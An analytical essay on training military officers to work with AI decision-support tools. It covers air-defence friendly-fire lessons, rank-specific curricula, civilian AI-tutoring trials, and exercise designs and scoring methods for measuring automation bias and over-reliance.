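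The proposed review requirement would take a lot of staff time. If each target went through three reviews of 20 minutes, 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working an eight-hour shift. If a rule demanded this on the first day of a war, reviewers would likely click through the 3,000 reviews quickly. A rule that set a minimum review for fixed sites with old files, and made units publish their review times inside the department, would require less review but might lead to more of it being done.

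Congress could also act. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository for failures and near misses. Much of its language comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons and so might apply to decision support. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The Pentagon budget request that Congress was considering would cut funding for the office that tests these systems by two-thirds.

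## Deciding what officers should learn, and when to let AI into the classroom

A headquarters can only follow a checking procedure if its officers can write an estimate, trace a source and draft a rival plan themselves. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, calls for anyone who uses military AI or approves its use to be trained in its limits so that they can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. It leaves each state to decide what to teach and how to test whether the teaching worked. It covers automation bias, which is trusting AI too much, but not the opposite error of trusting it too little, so a state could satisfy it with a course that taught officers to distrust good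 advice as well as bad.

### What air-defence accidents suggest about training

Doctrine and training can change how far people rely on a machine. The CSET study *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them as hostile or not, and can fire without further human input while a crew supervises. But the two services prepared their crews very differently.

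Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. Training relied on rote drills. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had confirmed the software's mistake. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* says that the Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for stressing drills over critical thinking. Hawley, an Army researcher who studied Patriot crews, later wrote in a letter, *Controlling armed robots*, that the Army was backing away from the fully automatic mode, "albeit slowly".

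The crews also faced a base-rate problem. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones, so at least 82 per cent of its alarms would have been false. The real numbers would differ because many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, but a crew drilled to fire quickly needed to know how rare real targets were.

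The Navy, by contrast, encouraged sailors to question its Aegis system. Several sailors help identify each radar contact on an Aegis ship, and a training manual warns them that some of the equipment may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after reporting that it was descending towards them, when Aegis showed it climbing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress.

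This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is better for the Army than for the Navy. The Army published its guidance the year before its accidents. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down, so its warnings may partly be a response to that. Missile defence also allows less time to react than most ship defence, which gave the Army a reason to automate more.

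Poor design may explain much of what happened on the Vincennes. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the Aegis display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and subtract in their heads, on paper or on a calculator during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. CSET's researchers write that Aegis had identified the plane as civilian, whereas *Machine Failing* mentions only accurate altitude data. If the crew had only the altitude data, the shootdown is better evidence of a bad display than of distrust of machines. Officers therefore need to learn when a tool is too badly designed to use safely, and whom to tell.

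### What each rank needs

A cadet will soon lead about 30 soldiers and act on labels that software puts on a screen. A mid-career staff officer, usually a major, runs the tools and drafts what the commander reads. A senior commander may hardly use the tools but is responsible for the result. The table lists proposed skills for each.

| Subject | Cadet | Mid-career staff officer | Senior commander |
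|---|---|---|---|
| How models fail | Makes a classifier mislabel a truck and works out why | Knows where the headquarters' own tools fail, and retests them after updates | Knows which failures could kill civilians or lose the battle |
| Probability | Calculates what share of flagged buildings are military | Estimates the base rate in a new area and spots copied reports | Asks for the base rate and how sure the staff is of it |
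| Sources of evidence | Traces one symbol back to its sensor | Knows which databases do not feed the map | Asks what each approval rested on |
| Planning without AI | Plans a platoon attack with a map and pencil | Plans a brigade river crossing with the network down | Chooses a plan from a ten-minute spoken briefing |
| Disagreeing with a tool | Defends a different answer in front of the class | Puts an objection on the page that the commander signs | Protects people who object, and orders a tool switched off |

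Making a model fail is probably the quickest way to learn how models fail. A cadet could train a small classifier on summer photographs of trucks, then test it on photographs taken in snow. Lessons about a particular product go out of date within months, but this one should last longer because any model may be used in conditions unlike those in its training data. The probability needed to interpret a claim that a detector is "90 per cent accurate" is no harder than school arithmetic, but remembering to use it takes practice.

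Disagreement is the hardest subject for a school to teach, because a course can show a major how to object but can't give them the authority to do it effectively. The people who reportedly gave warnings before the Minab strike needed a superior who would act on them, not another lesson on outdated data. A general who humiliates the first officer to question the software can undo years of teaching, so senior courses should make generals practise hearing objections as well as asking for them.

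### A sample sequence across a career

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Academy, first half | Writing, map reading, probability, platoon plans by hand | Laboratory sessions on making models fail |
| Academy, second half | Each cadet writes an estimate first | Cadets compare it with a model's and find the errors in both |
| Captains' course | A company plan in two hours | The same kind of problem with a planning tool |
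| Staff college | One full brigade plan at the start and another at the end | Most other exercises, including some in which the tool is right and the staff is wrong |
| Senior command course | A spoken defence of a decision | Setting limits on what tools may do, and hearing objections |
| Every year in post | One day of planning with the network down | A briefing on what has changed in the unit's tools |

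Probability and writing come first because every later stage uses them and they do not go out of date. Cadets make AI models fail before they plan with one, so that their first strong impression isn't that AI always works. They plan by hand before planning with software because an officer who has never written a plan has little to compare the machine's plan with. But the software should follow soon after, because new lieutenants will encounter these tools in their first job. If an academy leaves AI out for all four years, they will have to learn it informally from colleagues.

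Staff college gets the most time with AI because majors do most of the work that these tools change. Senior officers come last only because of their age. An armed force starting now should not wait 20 years for trained cadets to become generals. More than 100,000 Americans already use Maven, so it makes sense to begin with staff colleges, commanders about to take up a post and people who already have accounts.

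### What military schools do now

West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and responsible use of AI, though the experiment with its cadets could not establish that this teaching protected them from wrong advice. The US Army's other schools have moved quickly. Beagle (2025), writing as the general in charge of many of them, reports in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* that some cyber courses now include more than 1,300 hours of data science and that a new policy lets students use tools that extend their cognitive abilities. In a pilot, a group of sergeants' average score on a data-literacy test rose from 62 to 92 per cent after training. That is a large improvement in knowledge, but Beagle mentions no comparison group, and a data-literacy test does not measure whether a sergeant will question a wrong recommendation.

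Smaller countries have a harder time. In February 2025, the Baltic Defence College in Estonia brought together thirteen Baltic and Nordic defence organisations, including military schools, ministries and parts of NATO headquarters. Combes (2025), in *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*, reports that schools cannot use the real systems because they are classified, cannot afford equivalents, and revise their courses once a year while AI changes every month. Combes therefore wants schools to teach skills that carry over to future tools. This is sensible, although classification does not always keep AI out of the classroom, since the US Army War College ran exercises with Donovan on a classified network.

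The workshop participants distinguished command from control. In *Editorial Introduction* (Combes, 2025), command means leadership, authority and responsibility, which stay with people. Control means processing information, coordinating and monitoring, which AI can help with. The participants also described three ways of dividing the work: AI finds patterns and people judge what they mean, AI generates options and people weigh the ethics, or people set the aims and AI watches for changes that affect them.

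The distinction clarifies who is accountable, but it is a poor guide to what officers should study. It treats generating options as work AI can take over, yet a commander's choice depends heavily on which options the software generates. A school that concentrated on "command" subjects could graduate officers who have excellent ethics but don't understand why all three of the software's plans start on the same day. The workshops collected practitioners' views and did not measure decisions, so the three patterns are suggestions that still need testing.

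Barroso and Ferreira (2026) complain in *Emerging Technologies In Military Training* that the Portuguese army teaches its lieutenants and captains mainly through lectures and exams. They propose tactical decision games, AI-enabled simulations, teams that attack each other's plans, and time to reflect afterwards. They focus on captains partly because Army Command can change their courses without anyone else's approval. In a short learning guide, the Royal Australian Air Force asks teachers to balance AI-assisted study with independent reasoning.

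Outside the West, the public record is much thinner. Combes summarises a study of three Turkish military schools that found very little use of AI. Combes also describes work by the Finnish researchers Puranen and Kukkola on Chinese and Russian military writing. Chinese authors expect AI to transform war by 2050 and beyond, with people and machines fused together, while Russian authors mostly expect it to improve existing systems by about 2030. These predictions about war give little evidence of how Chinese officers are taught. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander" for computer war games and confined it to the laboratory, but the college's research may be quite different from what its students learn.

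### Three policies for the classroom

Those who would keep AI out of class argue that people learn by struggling. They say an officer who has never had to reduce a 40-page order to three tasks will not notice what a summary has lost. They add that learning to plan takes years, while anyone can learn to use a chatbot in a week, and that the network may fail on the first day of a war. Few people in military education publicly defend a complete ban. Armstrong, a teacher at the Baltic Defence College whose book review Combes summarises, does not call for one but doubts that learning by experiment suits such a high-stakes profession. Some civilian teachers strongly discourage AI use without banning it. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course in which staff told students in the standard version that using AI for homework would probably hurt their exam results.

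The second policy is to require students to master skills without AI before they use it. Woessner (2025), in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, compares this to making children learn arithmetic before they get calculators. Woessner, a dean at the US National Defense University, wants students to use AI but also to pass regular tests of reading, writing and reasoning without it, such as handwritten papers and oral exams. At the Army War College, Woessner saw students defer to a chatbot even though they readily challenged their classmates. The chatbot seldom gave a definite answer, but the way it framed the debate steered them.

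James Lacey of Marine Corps University favors the third policy, using AI throughout. Woessner reports Lacey's view that AI can "dramatically" enhance critical thinking by producing different perspectives and challenging assumptions, and that trying to keep students away from it is futile. Lacey's students have used it to write papers and, in one case, to predict the questions in an oral exam. Beagle also rejects the fear that AI will make soldiers lazy, and expects those who use it responsibly to become more astute. Supervision matters because a teacher in a small seminar can ask students to defend what AI wrote.

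The exam prediction is relevant to both positions. Oral exams are a weaker safeguard if students memorise answers that AI has written. But a student who can explain those answers under questioning has learned something, even if the preparation began with AI.

Woessner and Lacey both want graduates who can work with AI, but they disagree about whether officers develop judgement by doing the work that AI now does. If reading reports and drafting plans by hand teaches a captain to spot a weak plan, handing that work to software early on could leave the captain unable to check it later. If most of that work is drudgery, a captain who spends the saved hours criticising twenty machine-made plans may learn more than one who writes two by hand. The answer probably differs from task to task. Formatting an order is unlikely to teach much judgement, but deciding which of its tasks matters most could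 teach a good deal.

Augier and Porchia's *AI in Military Education* borrows three terms from medicine for the ways AI can harm skills. "Never-skilling" means failing to develop a skill, "mis-skilling" means learning a wrong habit from AI, and "de-skilling" means losing a skill one had. Having officers master a skill before they use AI for it guards mainly against never-skilling. It does not by itself prevent de-skilling in a colonel who planned well at 30 but has let software do the planning since, so the sample sequence includes a day without the network every year.

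### What trials in civilian classrooms found

The most alarming result comes from a University of Maryland experiment that Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In autumn 2025, they randomly chose which of 30 instructors, teaching 2,379 students in all, would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor, which is like moving a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for that drop was weaker.

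It is not clear that the tutor caused this by doing students' thinking for them. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15 per cent of the students who had access ever used it, and that about 40 per cent of those had a single session. If that 15 per cent accounted for the whole fall of 0.29, their grades would have had to drop by about 1.9 standard deviations, which is hard to believe because it would take an average student into the bottom 3 per cent. The official tool may have made students feel free to use other chatbots, or instructors who had it may have taught differently. With only 30 instructors, the result could also be due to chance.

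The Maryland tutor also did little tutoring. It normally gave direct answers, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. Nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial is a good warning against adding a chatbot to a course without changing the course itself.

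In Sierra Leone, teachers had a much larger role. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Google asked teachers to use its Gemini model, in Guided Learning mode, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils' results rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The pupils came from 12 schools in a single district (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026), so the result may not hold elsewhere. Google was also testing its own product, although it registered the trial plan in advance. And learning school mathematics is very different from the operational planning that majors do.

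A third trial took place in a setting closer to a staff college. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, invited instructors in subjects such as statistics and decision analysis to design their own AI tools. Some built simulated people for students to interview, and most made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. In a comparison of classes, average scores in supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.51. The researchers left out courses whose exams had not reliably excluded AI. That rule is easy to defend, but they had not registered it beforehand. They also could not tell which designs helped.

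Maryland's instructors could also adapt their tool, but few did. The contrast suggests that AI helps when a teacher works to build it into the course. A military school would have to give instructors time for that. Saving instructors time with AI is a separate aim from improving students' learning, and Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports a trial in which teachers' own use of AI reduced students' motivation.

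One experiment counts against strictly requiring mastery before AI use. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read by themselves first. Those with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test. However, reading a text once is far from mastering it, and the test followed a single period of study. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that requiring students to get three answers right in a row did not by itself improve what they remembered later. The most encouraging later results came from combining that rule with an AI tutor, though the gains were only marginally significant.

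All this evidence concerns material with known answers, so it is most useful for deciding how to teach subjects like probability or staff procedure. It gives little support for either banning AI completely from those lessons or handing out a chatbot without changing the course. A school could reasonably have students attempt each problem before they ask AI, and test them regularly without it, for example in small-group tutorials. In *What's Old Is New*, students still handed in written homework, but staff graded them only on their performance in the tutorials. The study reports improved learning, though some of the gain may have come from extra hours, since the comparison group's weekly sessions were optional.

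### Whether AI erodes command intuition

Exams cannot settle whether AI weakens a commander's judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that it does. They start from *coup d'œil*, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly and see what to do. Officers develop this ability by making decisions under uncertainty, so they lose practice when software makes those decisions first. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe three ways this happens. Commanders get used to deferring to the machine, people think more alike because they use similar models, and political choices are built into the software's design, where commanders don't see them.

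The proposed remedies are for academies to make officers write out their reasoning, to appoint people to challenge it, to keep records of possible bias, and to maintain a way of working on paper. These measures are cheap, and most would be worth having even if the theory were wrong.

The theory needs better evidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60 to 80 per cent of automated recommendations even when these were demonstrably wrong. Both groups in the West Point experiment followed wrong advice far less often, so this range cannot be a general rule. Even a high rate would measure how often people deferred during a study, not whether they had a lasting loss of ability.

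Better evidence of lasting loss comes from medicine and aviation. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent after the clinics began using AI for other patients. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so some other change may explain the drop. Kahn and colleagues describe similar worries about pilots after a 2009 crash in which an Air France jet's autopilot shut off over the Atlantic and the crew stalled the plane. Spotting a growth or recovering from a stall is a narrower skill than *coup d'œil*, but an officer who reads drone images all day uses a skill quite like spotting growths.

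AI could also give officers more practice. Few ever command a brigade in battle, so most have had to form their intuition from history, exercises and a handful of real emergencies. With a machine playing the enemy, a captain could fight fifty river crossings in a month and see how each turned out. Whether this builds good intuition depends on how realistic the simulated enemy is, and on whether the captain decides before the software suggests an answer.

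A staff college could test the claim by randomly assigning classes to three versions of the same year. Officers would plan without AI in the first, attempt each problem before using AI in the second, and use it freely in the third. At the end of the year, all officers would face unfamiliar problems with incomplete information and no AI, and judges who did not know which class each officer came from would rate their decisions. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the college would need about 175 officers in each group, and more in practice because classmates influence one another.

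If the free users decided as well as the others, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's argument would be much weaker. If they did worse but caught up after a week of practice, the loss would be real but easy to reverse. A gap that remained a year later would strongly support mastery first. The college should also test everyone with AI available, because most of them will work that way, and a small loss of unaided skill might be worth accepting for much better decisions with the tool. Colleges already choose one of these policies for whole classes without knowing which is best, so assigning classes to them randomly would add little risk for the students.

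## Running exercises that test reliance on AI

Comparing classes over a year would show how well officers decide after different kinds of teaching, but not how a tool influenced a particular decision. A shorter exercise can show that if the organisers control what the tool displays and compare groups that differ in only one respect. The table lists six such comparisons for staffs planning the river crossing.

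| What differs between groups | Influence it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Some have the AI tool and some don't | The tool's total effect on plans | Which feature of the tool had the effect |
| Some write a plan before seeing the machine's, some after | Anchoring | Whether the machine's plan was better |
| The tool gives some a false fact | Acceptance of wrong advice | Whether they would also reject right advice |
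| The tool silently leaves out the ford plan for some | The effect of a missing option | Whether a staff noticed the gap or simply thought of the ford |
| The same plans appear in different orders | The pull of the top of the list | Which order leads to better decisions |
| The tool fails halfway through for some | Dependence on the tool | Whether the loss of skill would last |

The organisers should assign staffs at random, because those that volunteer for the AI version probably differ from the rest in other ways. They should also count a staff of eight as closer to one result than to eight, since officers in the same room influence each other.

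### Staffs with and without AI

A staff that makes the same mistake as the AI may have followed it or made the mistake unaided. Running the exercise with a group that has no AI shows how common the mistake is anyway. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on a tutoring task. On questions where the AI's label was wrong, tutors who saw the label were wrong 66 per cent of the time, and online recruits who saw it were wrong 76 per cent of the time. People who saw no AI suggestions were wrong significantly less often on those questions. The AI's effect is only the difference between the error rates with and without its suggestions.

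Both groups need the same deadline, because the time an AI tool saves is part of its benefit. In the Air Force's third DASH experiment, AI tools produced plans in under a minute and people took about 19 minutes, according to Henley. A staff with such a tool would have about 18 more minutes for checking.

DASH compared people's plans with machines' plans, so its headline figures can't show what people would do if they were given a machine's plan. A test of reliance needs a third group, in which people use the tool. If this group does better than people alone but worse than the tool alone, the tool is helping them, but they are wrongly rejecting or changing some of its advice.

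### Plans written before or after the machine's

A figure influences people's estimates more when they see it before the relevant information than when they see it afterwards. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people saw such a figure, called an anchor, either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On average, the gap between the estimate and the anchor was 51 per cent of the gap between the truth and the anchor when the anchor came first, and 68 per cent when it came afterwards.

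For numbers, an exercise can measure the pull with a formula called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer first estimates 800 defenders, the machine estimates 400, and the officer settles on 600. The weight is (600 − 800) ÷ (400 − 800), or 0.5. An officer who ignored the machine would score 0, and one who adopted its figure would score 1. The formula does not measure good judgement, because moving to 600 would make the officer's estimate more accurate if there were 500 defenders but less accurate if there were 900.

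*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 per cent of the time an expert abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of those changes may have occurred because people can judge the same image differently the second time. A military exercise could include a group that reconsiders its plan without machine advice, for comparison.

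A staff may also follow a plan because the AI's explanation is persuasive. The experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) separates the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation itself. People choose a pension portfolio, then see an AI recommendation that is either aggressive or conservative, with or without an explanation. A staff college could do the same with a bold or a cautious crossing. If staffs adopt both plans more often when an explanation is included, the explanation is persuading them regardless of the plan's merits.

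### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that the organisers place in an exercise to see whether participants catch it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a well-designed example by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

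People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors received AI advice with planted errors and others received error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors scored 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 14 points lower with the errors, and concludes that this "isn't an education problem". The trial can't support that conclusion, because all the doctors had AI training and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Some of the 14-point gap also arose because the doctors given errors missed out on correct advice that the other group received.

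Organisers should plant surprising but correct reports in the AI tool's output, as well as errors. For example, the tool might correctly report that the enemy has left a bridge when the staff believes it is still there. A staff that rejects everything unexpected will catch every planted error but also reject this correct report.

### Missing and reordered options

Suppose 20 officers working alone see four crossing plans, and 20 others see only three because the organisers have left out the plan to use the ford. In the first group, 12 choose the ford. In the second, 3 officers think of it themselves and choose it. The omission has changed about nine decisions. Organisers should wait until the officers have decided before asking whether anything was missing, because asking earlier would hint that something was.

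To test whether the order of the plans affects officers' choices, each plan should appear first equally often. If 50 per cent of officers choose the bridge plan when it is listed first and 30 per cent choose it when it is listed last, its position changes the result by 20 percentage points. Each plan's description must stay the same wherever it appears, or the wording could also account for the difference.

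### Losing the tool midway

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took an AI assistant away from participants without warning. In their first experiment, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available and others solved them alone. Everyone then tried three more without help. Those who had lost the AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent.

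The comparison was unfair, as Liu and colleagues recognised, because they had excluded people who did badly in the first part, which weak students could pass with AI. In a second experiment they checked ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. They also gave the group without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it when the other group lost its AI, so that both groups were interrupted. A staff college should do the same, so that when one staff loses its planning software, the other also loses something, such as its printed tables of march times.

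People who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent afterwards, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may reflect the people more than the method. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, so they don't show how officers who have used a tool for a year would perform without it. Those officers might do much worse, or recover after an hour of practice.

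### When halving automation bias makes decisions worse

Suppose 40 officers each receive ten recommendations, three of them wrong, and either follow or reject each one. Rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as a correct decision. They do this before a training course and again afterwards with new cases.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 120 | 24 (20%) | 12 (10%) |
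| Right recommendations rejected, of 280 | 84 (30%) | 140 (50%) |
| Correct decisions, of 400 | 292 (73%) | 248 (62%) |

Officers were right 73 per cent of the time before the course and 62 per cent after it. If they had followed every recommendation without reading it, they would have been right 70 per cent of the time, so after the course their own judgement made their decisions less accurate. A school that counted only the first row would miss this and report that its course had halved automation bias.

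The course prevented 12 cases of following wrong advice but added 56 cases of rejecting right advice, so it did good overall only if following wrong advice is more than about 4.7 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That may well be true for strikes on fixed buildings, but it is hardly true for forecasts of spare parts.

The officers also became no better at telling good advice from bad. Before the course they followed 70 per cent of the right recommendations and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. Afterwards the gap was 40 points, whereas a course that taught officers to tell the two apart would have widened it.

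Higher scores can also mislead when they come from following the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made more correct decisions when the AI's advice came with more detail and an explanation (66.9 per cent, compared with 61.8), mostly because they followed it more often. Across the experiment, they followed about 72 per cent of the right advice and 61 per cent of the wrong advice. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have scored higher by following all its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people who accept everything from an accurate system are only complying with it. Their scores will drop as soon as the system is used in conditions it can't handle.

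Like the published West Point figures, such counts do not show who already agreed with the machine. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records each person's first answer, the advice and the final answer, and infers reliance only where the first answer and the advice differ. People rely on the machine too much when they drop a right answer for its wrong one, and too little when they start with a wrong answer and reject its right one.

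### Scoring stated confidence

An exercise can also ask officers how sure they are, and score the answer with a formula that weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the officer was right and 0 if not. The final score is the average across all judgements, and lower is better. Suppose an officer makes ten judgements, says "90 per cent sure" each time and is right seven times. Each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, so the average is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said "50 per cent" every time would also get 0.25, so the officer's overconfidence has cancelled out the benefit of knowing more.

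Saying "70 per cent" every time would have brought the average down to 0.21. An officer who said "90 per cent" for the seven right answers and "55 per cent" for the three wrong ones would get about 0.10, because the officer knew which answers were more likely to be wrong.

It helps to ask officers how confident they are both before and after they see the machine's advice. If they are right 60 per cent of the time in both cases, but their stated confidence rises from 60 to 90 per cent, their average score worsens from 0.24 to 0.33. The tool has made them more confident without making them more accurate, much as the chatbot did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

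### Small classes and delayed retests

A class of 12 officers who each see three wrong recommendations makes only 36 decisions about wrong advice. If officers follow wrong advice 20 per cent of the time on average, the class will usually follow between 3 and 12 of the 36 recommendations, with the variation due to chance alone. About one class in eight will follow four or fewer, so it will seem to have nearly halved its automation bias although nothing has changed.

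Even with 40 officers, the results in the scoring example are quite uncertain. The share of wrong advice followed fell by 10 percentage points, and the share of right advice rejected rose by 20. If every decision were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be roughly 1 to 19 points for the fall and 12 to 28 for the rise. The evidence that the course did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did good. Schools can reduce the uncertainty by using the same cases in several classes and pooling the counts.

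A test at the end of a course mostly measures what officers remember from recent lessons, and new habits can fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. A school should test again after perhaps three months and include officers who never took the course, to separate the course's effect from the experience everyone gains in the meantime.

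The retest should use a different tool that fails in different ways. If the first tool mislabelled trucks in snow, officers may have learned only to distrust identifications made in snow. A second tool that reports old sightings as new ones would show whether they had learned to check a tool's output. The second tool should also be wrong at a different rate, to show whether officers have only learned to reject a fixed share of recommendations, such as three in ten.

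### What military schools tried in 2025 and 2026

The US Army's Command and General Staff College, which teaches mid-career officers, has published the most detail. On 12 November 2025, 32 of its students tested plans in a wargame run by an AI agent that students and instructors had built. They first had two hours of instruction, including how to override the AI. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that they completed nine turns in a day, compared with about two in the usual dice game. The extra turns are useful practice. Hauck also says the AI revealed blind spots in the plans, but reports no comparison group and no count of wrong outputs students accepted.

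Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another wargame at the college that came closer to testing reliance on AI. In one turn, three American companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI estimated that the Americans would keep 75 per cent of their combat power and the enemy only 40. On a "gut check", the staff thought this was too optimistic. The AI explained that it had counted air and artillery support, which the planners had assumed would matter little. The staff then reran the turn with weaker support, and the American figure fell to between 55 and 70 per cent.

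The article says this "proved" that the AI's logic was sound. The reruns show that its answers changed sensibly with the inputs, but not that a real battalion would keep 75 per cent of its strength. The staff may have corrected its own mistake, or it may have dropped a justified doubt because of a good explanation. An independent estimate of the losses, written beforehand by officers outside the game, would have helped to show which happened.

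In the same wargame, two AI agents judged the same plan, one using a long, detailed prompt and the other a short prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks. The staff found the short prompt's results far more realistic, while the long prompt's results favoured American forces. This comparison isolates the effect of the prompt, but it comes from a single game and relies on the staff's own judgment of what was realistic.

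The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School let captains build their own tools. Aich reports in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that 13 students finished an optional course and that ten of their tools were good enough for planning exercises, including the amphibious exercise that began in February 2026. One tool cut the time needed to draw a command diagram to 20 or 30 minutes, so teams could compare several arrangements instead of presenting one. Strong planners quickly found flaws in polished AI products, but weak planners often missed them.

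This fits the radiologists' results, but it is an instructor's observation, not backed by counts, and the tool-builders were volunteers. The school could easily check it by giving all its students, up to 250 a year, the same flawed logistics plan and comparing the flaws each student finds with that student's earlier planning marks.

At least one military syllabus has students look for seeded errors in AI-written documents. *Training Curricula* (Morgan, 2026) sets out a two-hour course for everyone at the Marine Corps' communications school, with 25 minutes on judging AI output. Students get ten minutes to mark up three AI-written documents, and the instructor counts who caught each error before revealing the answers. One document cites an order that does not exist. Another gives a check-in procedure that omits the medical, dental and finance offices, which students can catch only if they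 know how a unit really works. The worksheet also has a space for what the AI got right, which is a good way to discourage blanket suspicion. No results appear to be public.

Other schools have used AI mainly as a teaching aid. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI played the higher headquarters. A few Army War College seminars used language models to speed up the judging of tabletop games, according to the college's journal War Room (2026). Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026) lists a tournament called Mindgame that sets service members against AI. But players who only fight an AI never have to decide whether to take its advice.

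### Practice fields and red teams

In *Educating for Cognitive Resilience*, Posey, who teaches at the Army War College, argues that slides can make officers familiar with cognitive warfare but can't build judgement. Posey wants "practice fields", low-stakes settings where students practise what they will later do for real and then reflect on it. In a wargame about China, Posey's students discovered that supplying forces under attack was essential to success. Posey believes they understood this better by playing than they would have by being told.

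Posey also notices that groups short of time rush to agree, and suggests letting them do so, then asking how an enemy could exploit the decision. This would work well with an AI plan that everyone accepted in the first five minutes. The evidence for practice fields comes from teaching experience and from the US Navy's wargames before the Second World War. Neither included a comparison group, so the evidence makes practice fields plausible but doesn't show how much they improve decisions.

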